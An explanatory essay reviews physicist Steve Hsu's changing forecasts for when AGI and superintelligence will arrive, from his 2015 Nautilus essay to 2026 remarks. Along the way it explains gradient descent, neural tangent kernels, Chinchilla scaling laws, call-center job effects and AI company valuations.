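# Steve Hsu on when AGI and machine superintelligence will arrive

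## Steve Hsu's early view that intelligence is hard to find, and what changed it

Steve Hsu is a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University who has written and spoken since 2015 about when machines might match or surpass human intelligence. He also works on predicting human traits from DNA. He co-founded Genomic Prediction, which tests IVF embryos, and SuperFocus.ai, which builds software around language models to stop them from inventing facts. He often discusses AI on his podcast, Manifold.

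Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work a human can. Superintelligence means AI clearly better than the best humans at nearly all such work. People define these terms differently, and Hsu's own dates have referred to different kinds of system, so a date from him means little unless we know which kind he meant.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the answer on. Large networks have billions of these weights, or parameters. Engineers set them by gradient descent, in which they measure the network's error on examples, calculate which direction to change each parameter to reduce it, make a small change and repeat. A large language model (LLM), such as the ones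 behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to be useful.

### The 2015 essay

In August 2015 Hsu doubted that AGI would arrive as soon as many experts expected. He began his essay for the science magazine Nautilus, *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, with *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey published in 2014 by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. In Hsu's summary, the experts expected computers to reach human-level ability around 2050 and superhuman ability less than 30 years later. He thought this confidence was "probably inflated".

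The summary simplifies the survey somewhat, because a single year hides the spread of opinion. Müller and Bostrom asked experts how likely high-level machine intelligence was within particular periods. Their sample also leaned towards people at futurist conferences. Scott Alexander pointed this out on the blog Slate Star Codex when a later survey drew 352 responses from researchers at mainstream AI conferences. The makeup of the sample gave some reason to discount the dates, though it was not Hsu's reason.

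His reason was that he saw AI as a search through an effectively infinite landscape of possible programs, of which only a tiny subset would behave intelligently. There are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Evolution did find intelligence, but by brute force, with trillions of competing organisms over billions of years. Hsu granted that silicon hardware was becoming capable of simulating a mammalian or even a human brain, but he argued that people had no good idea of how to find the right program to run on it. He compared AI researchers to islanders who live among the debris of the Second World War and imagine that they could make aluminium propellers themselves.

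Hsu blamed the overconfidence on availability, meaning that intelligence looks easy to make because examples of it are all around us. His point is stronger than he made it, because anyone who wonders how hard intelligence is to produce must live on a planet where evolution produced it. They would see the same examples whether evolution produces intelligence on most planets or on one in a billion.

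Hsu did not give his own date for AGI. He expected machines to be "much smarter" in 2050, which could describe almost any amount of progress. He also wrote that enhanced humans would drive change for the next 100 years and perhaps eventually be surpassed. Read literally, this means machines would not surpass genetically enhanced people until the 22nd century, if ever. That is a much higher bar than superintelligence, which is defined relative to today's humans.

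### Smarter people and smarter machines

The essay's second subject was enhanced humans. Thousands of places in the genome influence cognitive ability, each by a small amount, and Hsu estimated that improving all of them at once would add very roughly 100 standard deviations, or an IQ of over 1,000. A rough calculation gives a figure of this size. If N independent variants of equal size add up, the ordinary spread between people grows with the square root of N, because most people carry a mixture of good and bad variants that largely cancel out, while the gain from having every favourable variant grows with N. Measured in standard deviations, the possible gain is therefore of the order of √N, which is 100 for 10,000 variants. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that effects measured within the normal human range keep adding up far outside it, where nobody has any data.

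Hsu thought direct editing of embryos would "likely" begin by 2050 and would eventually produce people with greater cognitive ability than any historical figure. These people would build better machine learning methods, which would extract more from genomic data and so help produce still better minds. He predicted that with data from about one million human genomes, which he expected within about a decade, the learning algorithms in his own research would go through a phase transition, a sudden jump in their ability to predict traits from DNA.

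The loop mattered to the forecast for AI because Hsu thought machine learning was running into the limits of human understanding. Neural networks already beat people at some narrow tasks such as image recognition, but he called the work "largely an empirical black art". He thought a researcher might stumble on a design too complex to understand, but he found it hard to imagine systematic improvement without deeper comprehension, which might require better brains.

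Hsu had a professional interest in this conclusion. Nautilus identified him as a scientific adviser to BGI, the Chinese genomics company, and a founder of its Cognitive Genomics Lab. In October 2014 he had written an earlier essay for the magazine titled *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*. His interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it helps explain why he gave genetics such a large part in the solution in an essay about AI.

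### Search without brute force

Hsu's picture of search fits evolution, which tries a variant and gets little information beyond whether it left offspring. Gradient descent gets far more information from each trial. If θ is the full list of parameters and L(θ) is the network's error, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L lists how the error would change with each parameter and η is a small step size. Computing the gradient takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, even with a billion parameters. Each step therefore adjusts all the parameters at once, and training visits only a tiny fraction of the possible networks.

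Two further differences make evolution a poor guide to how hard it is to find intelligence. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, with intelligence as a by-product, whereas engineers can aim at intelligent behaviour directly. LLMs also learn from text that intelligent beings have already written. Hsu made this second point in 2023, when he said that the models got their concepts from human writing.

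Part of Hsu's early argument still holds, because people had to search for good architectures. An architecture is the layout that determines how information flows through a network, and someone has to choose it before gradient descent can tune the network. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind most LLMs, only in 2017. Hsu later raised doubts about whether the transformer is enough for AGI.

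The premise about understanding has held up less well. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Hsu (2020), in *David Silver on AlphaGo and AlphaZero*, remarked that humans still do not know how it plays, even with complete access to its internals. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), a theoretical paper, opens by stating that deep learning "remains poorly understood" despite its successes. Those successes continued anyway. Engineers had learned which changes to a network's size, data and training reliably reduced its error, and they could use that knowledge without knowing what the trained network was doing inside. Hsu's 2015 essay had not distinguished between knowing how to improve a network and knowing how it works.

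### The record from 2016 to 2022

Hsu returned to AI often in these years, but few of his dated forecasts are on record. In December 2016 and February 2017 he blogged about word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with related meanings near one another. He linked both posts in the notes to Manifold's *ChatGPT, LLMs, and AI* (2023). In August 2019, on *Manifold Episode #16*, he discussed AGI, runaway self-improvement and GPT-2, an early LLM, with John Schulman of OpenAI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Hsu at length in 2022, in *Steve Hsu*. The chapters cover topics including embryo selection, aging and elite education, but none is on AI.

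The 2020 post on AlphaGo is more revealing, although it gives no date for AGI or superintelligence. In it, Hsu recommended an interview with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and highlighted Silver's point that people had doubted whether large networks could be trained efficiently, not whether they could represent complicated enough functions. Once that doubt lifted, the remaining issue was more one of engineering than theory. This view is very different from the earlier analogy of the islanders and their propellers. A year later, in *Neural Tangent Kernels and Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning*, Hsu (2021) worked through a mathematical result on why training succeeds, again without giving any dates.

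### The 2023 Oxford lecture

In May 2023 Hsu released *Artificial Intelligence & Large Language Models*, a lecture he had given to theoretical physicists at Oxford. He described deep neural networks as a general framework for learning high-dimensional functions from data. A function is any rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into a label or half a sentence into its next word. If networks can efficiently learn almost any function with a compact description, and if nature consists largely of such functions, then building minds better than ours becomes an engineering problem. Hsu called this a heuristic supported by evidence, but "certainly not something that we know rigorously".

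The first piece of evidence is the mathematical proof that a large enough neural network can approximate essentially any continuous function. This shows that a suitable set of parameters exists, but not that training can find it.

In the 1980s and 1990s many researchers feared that gradient descent would get stuck in a local minimum, like a ball rolling downhill into a hollow well above the lowest point. Hsu explained why this intuition fails in high dimensions. A point where the ground is level is a true hollow only if the surface curves upwards in every independent direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, the chance of this with N parameters would be 1 in 2^N, which is negligible for a network with millions of them. Some direction nearly always still leads down. Hsu added a story from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, whose group once blamed local minima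 for a failed experiment and later found a bug in the code.

Curvatures are not really independent coin tosses. A physicist in the audience also objected that glasses have a huge number of dimensions and still get stuck. Hsu answered that physical systems have special symmetries that a generic network lacks. The questioner replied that spin glasses, which are disordered magnets with hardly any symmetry, should get stuck even more easily. Hsu conceded that the proofs don't meet even a physicist's standard of rigour. He said people believe the claim mainly because training sometimes slows down but never seems to stop for good.

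The most exact result comes from *Neural Tangent Kernel*, in which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler studied networks as their width, the number of units in each layer, grows without limit. The kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a training step on example x′ changes the network's output on example x. In an ordinary network, Θ keeps changing during training, which makes training hard to analyse. In a very wide network, so many parameters contribute to the output that each needs to change only slightly, by about 1/w for a network of width w in Hsu's notes, and in the limit of infinite width Θ stays constant.

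Let f be the list of the network's outputs on the training examples and y the list of correct answers. With squared error, training then follows df/dt = −Θ(f − y), whose solution is f(t) − y = e^(−Θt)(f(0) − y). If every eigenvalue of Θ is positive, every part of the error shrinks exponentially to zero.

Training a wide network behaves like a convex problem, one whose error surface is a single bowl with no other low points where training could get stuck. Squared error is always bowl-shaped as a function of the network's outputs, but the outputs normally depend on the parameters in a complicated way. As the network gets wider, that dependence becomes almost linear over the short distance the parameters have to move in training. Hsu stressed that training can therefore reach the lowest error in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size rather than exponentially.

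It is doubtful how far this applies to real LLMs. Hsu warned his audience that when he last followed the subject, it was unclear whether actual models fall within the wide-network regime. According to *Neural tangent kernels*, lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, training leaves the regime immediately in some settings. The tutorial *Understanding the Neural Tangent Kernel* reports that networks that stay inside it perform worse than those used in practice. The theorem shows that successful training has an explanation, but its firmest guarantees are for networks that are not the best ones.

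Hsu also argued, less formally, that the space of human concepts is fairly small. A child can read a newspaper after learning a few thousand Chinese characters, and LLMs of the time represented text as vectors of roughly 10,000 numbers, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". He inferred that the models had uncovered the geometry of that space. If he was right, intelligence is much easier to find than the infinite landscape of 2015 suggested. But engineers choose the length of those vectors, and Hsu himself observed that they could just as well choose 30,000. When a listener asked whether the number might be an artefact, he could only say what he believed.

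Theory was probably only part of the reason he changed his mind. Hsu showed the physicists GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, arranging a dinner by using a calendar and email, and said that a few years earlier he would not have thought a program could do it. He also admitted that he did not understand what some of the transformer's central components did, though he credited GPT-4's improvement over its predecessor to further refinement of those components. Eight years before, he had found it hard to imagine such systematic progress without deeper comprehension. By his reading of OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 still made things up roughly 20 to 30 percent of the time. By then he had a company selling a remedy for that fault, so his commercial interests had moved towards AI along with his opinions.

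None of these results supports a date. "Polynomial time" can mean a week or a thousand years, depending on the power and the constants. A proof that training reaches the lowest error on a set of examples does not establish how many examples general intelligence requires, where they will come from, or how the network will behave on cases unlike them. In the lecture, Hsu was "pretty confident" that existing data and computing power would easily produce superhuman ability in almost any narrow domain, but for superhuman general ability he said only "in the future". The one short horizon he gave, "a few years", was for an assistant made by attaching memory, planning and goals to an LLM, which he expected people to experience as "just, you know, AGI basically".

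## AI that seems general, AI that is general, and the effect on work

Hsu distinguished AI that ordinary people would take for AGI from what he called true AGI, and he expected engineers to build the first kind before the second. The assistant he had described at Oxford, an LLM with memory, planning and goals attached, belonged to the first kind. He noted that some people already saw GPT-4 as AGI. He explained the distinction on Manifold in mid-2023 to three engineers from SuperFocus, Ryan, Jordan and Rahul, and continued to use it afterward.

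Perceived AGI, the first kind of system, joins an LLM to separate programs for memory and planning. True AGI in Hsu's sense is a single trained neural network that contains language, memory, planning and goals. The usual definition of AGI is about what a system can do, so it would include a set of separate programs that could together do all human intellectual work. Hsu's definition would exclude that system because of how engineers built it.

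### An assistant for Ryan

Hsu's example was a personal assistant for Ryan. Engineers start with the next good LLM, perhaps GPT-5, which supplies the language and reasoning. They connect it to a reliable memory so that the assistant can look facts up instead of inventing them. The memory also records what Ryan has said to the assistant, and what it has done for him, over the past couple of years. Then they add a module for simple planning, which estimates whether Ryan is happy, looks up what pleased him before, checks his bank balance and makes suggestions. In a warehouse robot, the planning module would aim to move packages efficiently.

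If Ryan asks where to go on holiday, a program searches the memory for relevant records, such as trips he enjoyed, and pastes them into the prompt, the text that the LLM receives. The planning module adds a goal and a budget. The LLM uses this text to write a suggestion, and another program saves the exchange. Gradient descent has set the LLM's weights, which determine how it interprets the records and words its answer. People decide nearly everything else, including which records count as relevant, how many go into the prompt, what to save and how to score Ryan's happiness.

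In symbols, the answer is f_θ(q, R(q, M)), where q is the question, M is the memory, R is the rule for choosing records and θ is the LLM's list of parameters. Training adjusts only θ. If Ryan gets a bad suggestion because R fetched the wrong trip, an engineer has to notice and rewrite R. In a single network, R would have its own parameters, φ, and gradient descent would adjust θ and φ together to reduce the same error. The two designs differ less in practice, because the search program often contains a small neural network, but engineers usually train it separately.

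Rahul described the change similarly, as a move from engineering decisions to a network that learns the whole process. Hsu liked this description and added that, if things went well, training would find better settings than the engineers had chosen.

Hsu expected the modular assistant by about 2028, calling it his "model of what's gonna happen in the next five years". The single network would probably need conceptual breakthroughs at least as big as the transformer, and he said it "could be easily 10, 20 years" away, or between 2033 and 2043. He called this speculative. He was describing how long the work might take, and did not give a most likely or earliest year.

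Ryan disagreed about where this was heading. He expected true AGI to be modular too, and he didn't think anyone would get there just by building a transformer with two trillion parameters. He argued that an AI has to deal with the outside world, and that a network will still have to write code to fetch somebody's bank balance. Hsu asked whether training might eventually shape the way the memory feeds the LLM. Ryan said perhaps, but he wouldn't bet heavily either way. Hsu agreed that the modular route would produce amazing products, but he thought someone very clever would probably find a way to absorb all the parts into one trainable structure. Ryan said he would still bet on true AGI being modular.

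Hsu and Ryan were partly talking about different things. Ryan is right that AGI will need outside tools, because bank records will stay outside any network, however general it is. But Hsu was asking who decides when to use a tool and what to remember, which Ryan's point doesn't settle. Rahul had already pointed out that one large network could develop specialised regions, as the brain does, without an engineer defining them. The disagreement affects the predicted dates. If engineers can keep improving hand-joined modules until they do everything a person can, AGI in the usual sense needs no breakthrough and could arrive much sooner than Hsu's true AGI.

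The forecast also suited Hsu's company. SuperFocus sells LLMs connected to external memories, so he was predicting that his kind of product would impress the public long before anything made it obsolete. But he also knew from building these systems what they could do.

He gave a much longer horizon in The Latecomer's *The Future of Intelligence*, an interview from the same period, saying that "relatively soon, in the next hundred years", people would hand almost all science to artificial minds that are much better at it. That describes something close to superintelligence, and a limit of a hundred years is loose enough to be compatible with his other dates. Hsu also said that working with LLMs every day had modified his expectations about AGI, and he agreed that AI might advance faster than genomics. In 2015 he had expected enhanced humans to drive change for a century. Now he thought that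 how long humans could keep up would depend on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, and he didn't believe anyone could solve it rigorously.

### Whether the date has slipped

Hsu returned to perceived AGI in a live question-and-answer session in July 2025. He rejected a fast takeoff and called AGI by 2027 implausible, but said he was confident that within five to ten years "average people" would see the systems that engineers build as "really like an AGI", though AI scientists might not. The transcript attributes the next lines to the moderator, Alf, but they read like the rest of Hsu's answer. They describe a daily companion and adviser that can replace a lot of the work people do now.

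Five years from mid-2023 is 2028, and five to ten years from July 2025 is 2030 to 2035, so Hsu's date appears to have slipped by at least two years in two years. In summer 2024, he gave his estimate in model generations instead. He was "pretty sure" he could build such a system around an LLM one or two generations better than GPT-4, and he thought the next generation might come out in 2025.

Some of the delay in his forecast may come from his wording. In 2023 he described what he thought would happen, and in 2025 what he felt sure would happen. Someone can expect a thing to happen by 2028 but feel sure only that it will happen by 2035. He gave no sign in 2025, though, that he expected it before 2035.

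It is hard to say what would prove Hsu right, because he never specified how many people have to be convinced, or after how much use. The bar could be very low. When his friend Jim suggested in 2024 that even Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, could amaze the average person, Hsu conceded that people may have found it "pretty magical", although scientists and people in tech mostly complained about how bad it was. A usable test would set the number of people and the length of use beforehand. Researchers could give a random sample of adults the same assistant for a month, ask whether it handles intellectual work as well as a capable colleague, and count a majority as success. Repeating the test years later with the same assistant would show how much people's expectations had changed.

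Experts' impressions are also unstable. The podcaster Rob Wiblin recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Agents are LLMs that use other software to carry out long tasks. They had improved in the meantime, so Karpathy had some reason to change his mind, but an opinion that can reverse in two months is a poor way to date a milestone to within five years.

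The systems' abilities are easier to compare with the 2023 sketch. Hsu (2026), in *State of AI, Summer 2026*, described teams of agents in which one copy of a model proposes solutions, another checks them, and a program called a harness coordinates the work. Sometimes a strong model supervises weaker ones. He said a team with a large budget can perform ten or more times better than a single copy. Engineers still join these parts by hand and don't yet know how best to do it, which supports Ryan's view. However, Hsu attributed most of the models' progress in mathematics and physics to post-training, the later stages of training, in which they learn to reason from examples prepared largely by human experts. An LLM can therefore work out many steps that the 2023 design left to a separate planner. Rahul's prediction has also partly come true, without a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer.

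By late 2026, the companion and adviser Hsu described in July 2025 largely existed, and it was doing a lot of paid work. Hsu estimated that AI writes perhaps 90 percent or more of the code at the labs and many software companies. If this is what perceived AGI means, it arrived within the five years he allowed in 2023 and well before 2030, so his original estimate was better than his revision. The main reason for doubt is reliability. Wiblin notes that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and Hsu warned researchers to check the models' output very carefully or risk wasting a huge amount of time.

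### Call centers and the wait for reliable AI

Reliability had been central to Hsu's business from the start. In the 2023 conversation, he said the goal of his company, SuperFocus, was AI whose answers people would act on without checking. He imagined someone asking for a 1,000-watt microwave oven that fits a particular space and buying whatever the AI suggested. A mistake would cost about a hundred dollars in money and trouble. Ryan thought SuperFocus could already build this, and Hsu said that LLMs were "not that far" from being part of such decisions.

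A year later, Hsu had tried to sell the idea to large companies. In Singapore, he demonstrated a customer service AI to the heads of Teleperformance, one of the world's largest call center operators, whose share price had fallen since ChatGPT appeared. SuperFocus built the AI's memory from the materials companies use to train human agents, and restricted its conversation to topics the memory covered. The AI had to turn speech into text, consult its memory, compose an answer and speak it within about two seconds, because a longer pause feels strange on the phone. Teleperformance then used the technology at the openings of three of its AI labs, in Seoul, Tokyo and Shanghai. Another customer wanted an AI that could troubleshoot all 300 models of smart television it had sold over more than 20 years.

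Hsu claimed that such systems could be almost completely reliable because each one covers a small, finite subject, whereas a search engine has to handle the whole internet. But he knew of very few cases where a company had deployed an LLM and could rely on it as it would on the person it replaced, and "almost none at scale". He said more were coming that summer, but that progress would be much slower than people thought.

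This delay fits the hype cycle, a pattern Hsu remembered from the early internet. Investors get excited about a technology and bid up prices, then become too pessimistic when it earns little. Engineers keep working on it, and much later it has the effects that the enthusiasts promised. In the 1990s, people paid a lot for companies selling pet food online, but Amazon needed a decade or two to become the profitable giant they had imagined. Hsu thought that language models "could go through something like that". The comparison supports a delay, but not one of any particular length. By 2026, Hsu said that AI companies were selling a lot of valuable output to programmers, so the situation had changed in at least one field.

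Hsu went from Singapore to Manila, where SuperFocus had customers and one of its investors. Outsourced services of this kind bring in about $40 billion a year, which he put at 10 percent of the Philippine economy, and a call center job is a common way into the middle class. He said the shock to the country would be huge if AI replaced half of these jobs over the next five years, but he gave no probability that this would happen. He noticed that the owners of the companies understood what was coming and wanted to work with AI firms, while the workers mostly did not.

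He then asked whether the typical worker is more like a blacksmith or a horse. When cars arrived, blacksmiths lost work but could learn another trade, whereas horses never recovered. Hsu feared that many people were a little closer to the horses, though he added that he could be wrong. The answer depends on how general AI becomes. Workers replaced by a system that can only answer questions about televisions can move to other jobs, but retraining won't help much if AI can learn the next job as quickly and cheaply as they can.

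By April 2025 Hsu's estimates for call centers were high. A chapter of his interview in *The difference between early and late AI adopters* (2025) is titled "AI Agents can replace 80-90% of call center calls". The share of jobs replaced could be smaller, because the calls left for humans will tend to be the hardest. If AI took 85 percent of calls and each remaining call lasted three times as long, people would still have about 45 percent of the original work.

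Employment has so far fallen much less than that. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global headcount was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight, with the steepest drop in the latest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call center employment tracked other office work before ChatGPT, but afterwards it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. That comparison makes a general slump an unlikely explanation, although it doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

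The jobs people took after leaving give some support to both of Hsu's analogies. In the middle-income countries, Revelio Labs found that half of those who moved went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent got jobs in technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent. Most of these workers found other work, as the blacksmiths did, but it was seldom better than the work they had left.

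In the Philippines, employment seems to have grown instead. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), by the economist J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times, reports that the country's contact centers and related services added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million. The figure comes from the industry's own association (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*), an employers' group that has some interest in reporting growth. Half of the 2024 workforce would be about 810,000 people. To reach that by mid-2029, five years after Hsu spoke, employment would have to fall about 19 percent a year from the end of 2025.

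Even with this growth, hiring might have been faster without AI. The Straits Times cites a study in which AI assistance helped support workers resolve 15 percent more issues per hour, which could help firms win more business or let them manage with fewer people. The wider outsourcing industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan sees the cut partly as a correction of ambitious expectations, since the old target required growth of 9.6 percent a year and the industry grew 3.7 percent in 2025.

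AI may even be moving work to the Philippines. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labor is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier, and an early AI translation feature on eBay had raised exports by 17.5 percent. This would help explain why jobs disappeared first in rich countries. But the benefit to the Philippines would be temporary if the AI that helps a worker in Manila compete with one in Ohio can later do the whole job.

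### Cheap tokens and expensive shares

Hsu argued in summer 2026 that even if AI transforms the economy, the companies leading its development may not earn the profits their investors expect. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars each. His argument starts from the price of tokens, the words and pieces of words that an LLM reads and writes. Someone who asks a chatbot a question hardly needs to think about this price, but a team of agents may use millions of tokens on one project.

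Developers therefore have a reason to send easier tasks to cheaper models. Hsu's example was GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which he considered almost as good as the best American models at programming and very cheap to run. Chinese labs have less computing power, partly because of American sanctions, so they have had to make their models efficient. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models, he saw total use growing very fast while the number of tokens from American models stayed roughly flat. Chinese models accounted for most of the growth.

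Hsu pointed out that share of tokens differs from share of revenue, because American models might cost five or ten times as much per token. If Chinese and American models supplied equal numbers of tokens at those prices, the Chinese models would receive only about 9 to 17 percent of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers can also switch suppliers unusually easily, and its figures exclude purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The data are better evidence that developers will switch when it is easy than that American labs are losing the whole market.

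Still, a share price depends heavily on future growth. In a simple model, a company whose yearly profit C grows at a rate g forever is worth C/(r − g), where r is the return that investors require. If r is 10 percent, cutting g from 7 percent to 1 percent reduces the company's value from about 33 times its yearly profit to 11 times, even though profits never fall. Hsu gave the example of a similar drop, with OpenAI worth $300 billion instead of a trillion. He thought that would still be one of the most remarkable business successes in history, but anyone who had bought at a trillion would have paid more than three times what the company was worth.

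## Scaling, training data and the 2024 forecast of 20 to 30 years

In summer 2024 Hsu put most of his probability on superintelligence arriving "in 20 to 30 years". He had spent the previous weeks talking to people at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of the talk was about whether models would keep improving as they got bigger. The companies had been relying on scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's performance and its size, training data and computing power.

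### Why bigger models need more text

The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 paper by researchers at DeepMind, and people usually call it Chinchilla after the model in the paper:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the error that would remain even with a perfect model, because nobody can always guess the next word. A/N^a is the extra error from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra error from having too little text. The researchers trained many models of different sizes and fitted the formula to the results, which gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

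Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. With these numbers, the size term is 0.0835 and the data term is 0.1632, so the loss is about 1.937. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, which means that a company with 100 times as much computing power can spend it in different ways:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Loss from the formula |
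|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.937 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 100 | 1.871 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.814 |

The two larger runs use the same amount of compute, but the one with no extra text lowers the loss by only 0.066, compared with 0.123 for the other. Making the model bigger does not reduce the data term, so even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would lower the loss by only 0.0835.

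The example goes well beyond the evidence. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the researchers demonstrated the relationship on models with up to 16 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, and did not establish whether it would hold at larger scales. Loss is also an indirect measure of ability, so nobody can tell from a fall of 0.1 whether a model will be able to do original physics.

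### The odds of a slowdown

In *AI Global Odyssey*, a July episode of Manifold, Hsu (2024) reported "maximal uncertainty" about whether the next models would stay on the scaling curve. A longtime Google researcher with roughly Hsu's views gave a 70 percent chance that the step from GPT-4 to the next generation would be smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Hsu himself put the chance of "a little bit of a slowdown" at at least 50 percent. He had met nobody who was 95 percent confident that scaling would continue.

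Hsu expected the cause to be a shortage of good text. Companies had already collected most of the web, digitised books and scholarly journals, and their training sets contained trillions of tokens. Getting ten times more would mean using worse material, such as Facebook posts and Google searches, or synthetic data, which is text written by models. He thought the money, energy and chips for the next step were available, and that the architecture could probably support it.

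Hsu's figure of ten times more text fits the scaling law. The Chinchilla researchers found that a company with four times the computing power should double both the size of the model and the amount of data, so the text should grow with the square root of the computation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each new GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training computation as the last, which would call for about ten times as much text.

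Later estimates supported Hsu's view that computing power was not the obstacle. Researchers measure training runs in FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers (Filan, 2024, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*). Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a network of American data centers could power a run of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. If GPT-4 took around 10^25 FLOP, even the low end is about 2,000 times as much. By the square-root rule, a run of that size would need about 45 times as much text as GPT-4 used.

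Hsu's prediction was less precise than its percentages make it look, because he described the slowdown both as a smaller improvement than last time and as a smaller improvement for a given increase in size, data and computing power. The formula already implies diminishing returns. In the example, raising N and D tenfold reduces the loss by 0.123, but a second tenfold increase reduces it by only 0.061. A disappointing model can therefore lie exactly on the curve, especially if its makers ran out of text. The law fails only if a model does worse than the formula predicts for its actual size and data.

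### LeCun and the search for a better design

Hsu expected a slowdown soon because of data, but he thought AGI could take decades because of architecture. He agreed with Yann LeCun that much better designs than the transformer exist but are still unknown, and that true AGI probably needs one. Hsu thought people misread LeCun as negative about LLMs. In his account, LeCun thinks LLMs are great, but that they supply something like the brain's language center and other parts still have to be invented.

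In an interview in Daedalus, LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun describes one of the missing parts as a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action without simulating every detail. Given the present situation s and a possible action u, the model estimates the next situation, g(s, u), and a program searches for the u whose predicted result comes closest to the goal. LeCun would use this to design chemical compounds, treat patients and control robots. An LLM may learn some of the same relationships from text, since predicting a sentence about a falling glass is easier for a system that represents how glass behaves. LeCun and people who expect scaling to be enough disagree mainly about how far that learning can go.

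Hsu's friend Jim had a different complaint, that neural networks already get far more data than a baby does. He thought there must be a better way to train them, perhaps something other than gradient descent. Hsu doubted it, citing the result on very wide networks that he had explained at Oxford. But that result doesn't address how many examples training needs.

Hsu also pointed out that a system could learn less efficiently than a brain and still become superhuman, given enough data and computers. But this makes a new architecture less necessary. The case for a new architecture is strongest if the data really are running out, because then companies can't make up for inefficient learning with more text.

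Hsu thought the need for a new architecture could mean a long wait because testing each candidate is expensive. Somebody has to propose a radically different design and then train it, at perhaps a billion dollars a run. Most ideas fail, so this has to happen many times. Hsu said he could easily tell stories in which it took another 20 or 30 years.

Researchers can avoid much of this expense, though, by training small versions of a new design, fitting a scaling law to the results and comparing it with the transformer's. The smallest models in the Chinchilla study had only 70 million parameters. Some designs that do well at this stage won't do well at larger sizes, so researchers will still need expensive tests, but only for the best candidates. Several companies can run these tests at the same time, and AI may eventually take over part of the search.

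### What "in 20 to 30 years" means

When Jim asked whether his estimate was around 20 to 30 years, Hsu seemed to say no, but then said that most of his probability distribution was that "in 20 to 30 years, we will have super intelligences". This could mean that superintelligence will probably exist by 2044 to 2054, or that it will probably arrive between those years and not before.

The first reading fits the rest of the conversation better. Hsu later called 20 to 30 years "a slow scenario", which would be an odd name for his central estimate. He did say that runaway improvement in the next few years seemed implausible, but that leaves a long period between then and 20 years out.

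The difference greatly affects the date by which superintelligence is as likely as not to have arrived. Suppose that it has the same chance h of arriving in each year, if it hasn't arrived already. The probability that it arrives within t years is then about 1 − e^(−ht), which reaches 50 percent after 0.69/h years. If "most" meant 60 percent by mid-2049, the middle of Hsu's range, the probability would reach 50 percent in about 2043. If it meant 90 percent, the probability would reach 50 percent in early 2032. The chance is unlikely to be the same every year, but the calculation shows that the range of 20 to 30 years doesn't narrow the date much by itself.

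He also said that the exact nature of the system he had in mind was undefined, but that it would be "clearly better than human". He seems to have counted even his modular assistant, an LLM with separate software attached, as a possible route to something like superintelligence. If so, the date doesn't depend on finding a new architecture, although the need for one had been his main reason for expecting a long wait.

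Hsu was more confident of a weaker claim, that over the next 10 to 20 years people would "for sure" build AI vastly superior to humans in many non-trivial ways, even if it lacked a self or the drives that evolution gave us. It might just be extremely good at helping with problems in theoretical physics or mathematics. Such a system would not be AGI or superintelligence, because it could far exceed people at some kinds of work and be useless at others. Jim replied that machines had outdone people in some ways ever since they could multiply. Hsu agreed, but thought this had more psychological force now that machines could talk.

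Hsu returned to these subjects that August in *Letter from Reykjavik*. He spent about 11 minutes on very large training runs and another minute on synthetic data, followed by a five-minute chapter titled "Is the Transformer architecture enough for AGI?"

### Aschenbrenner's case for 2027

Many of the people Hsu met that summer were discussing *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", in the words of the abstract for his Stanford talk (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Situational Awareness*, 2024). He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027.

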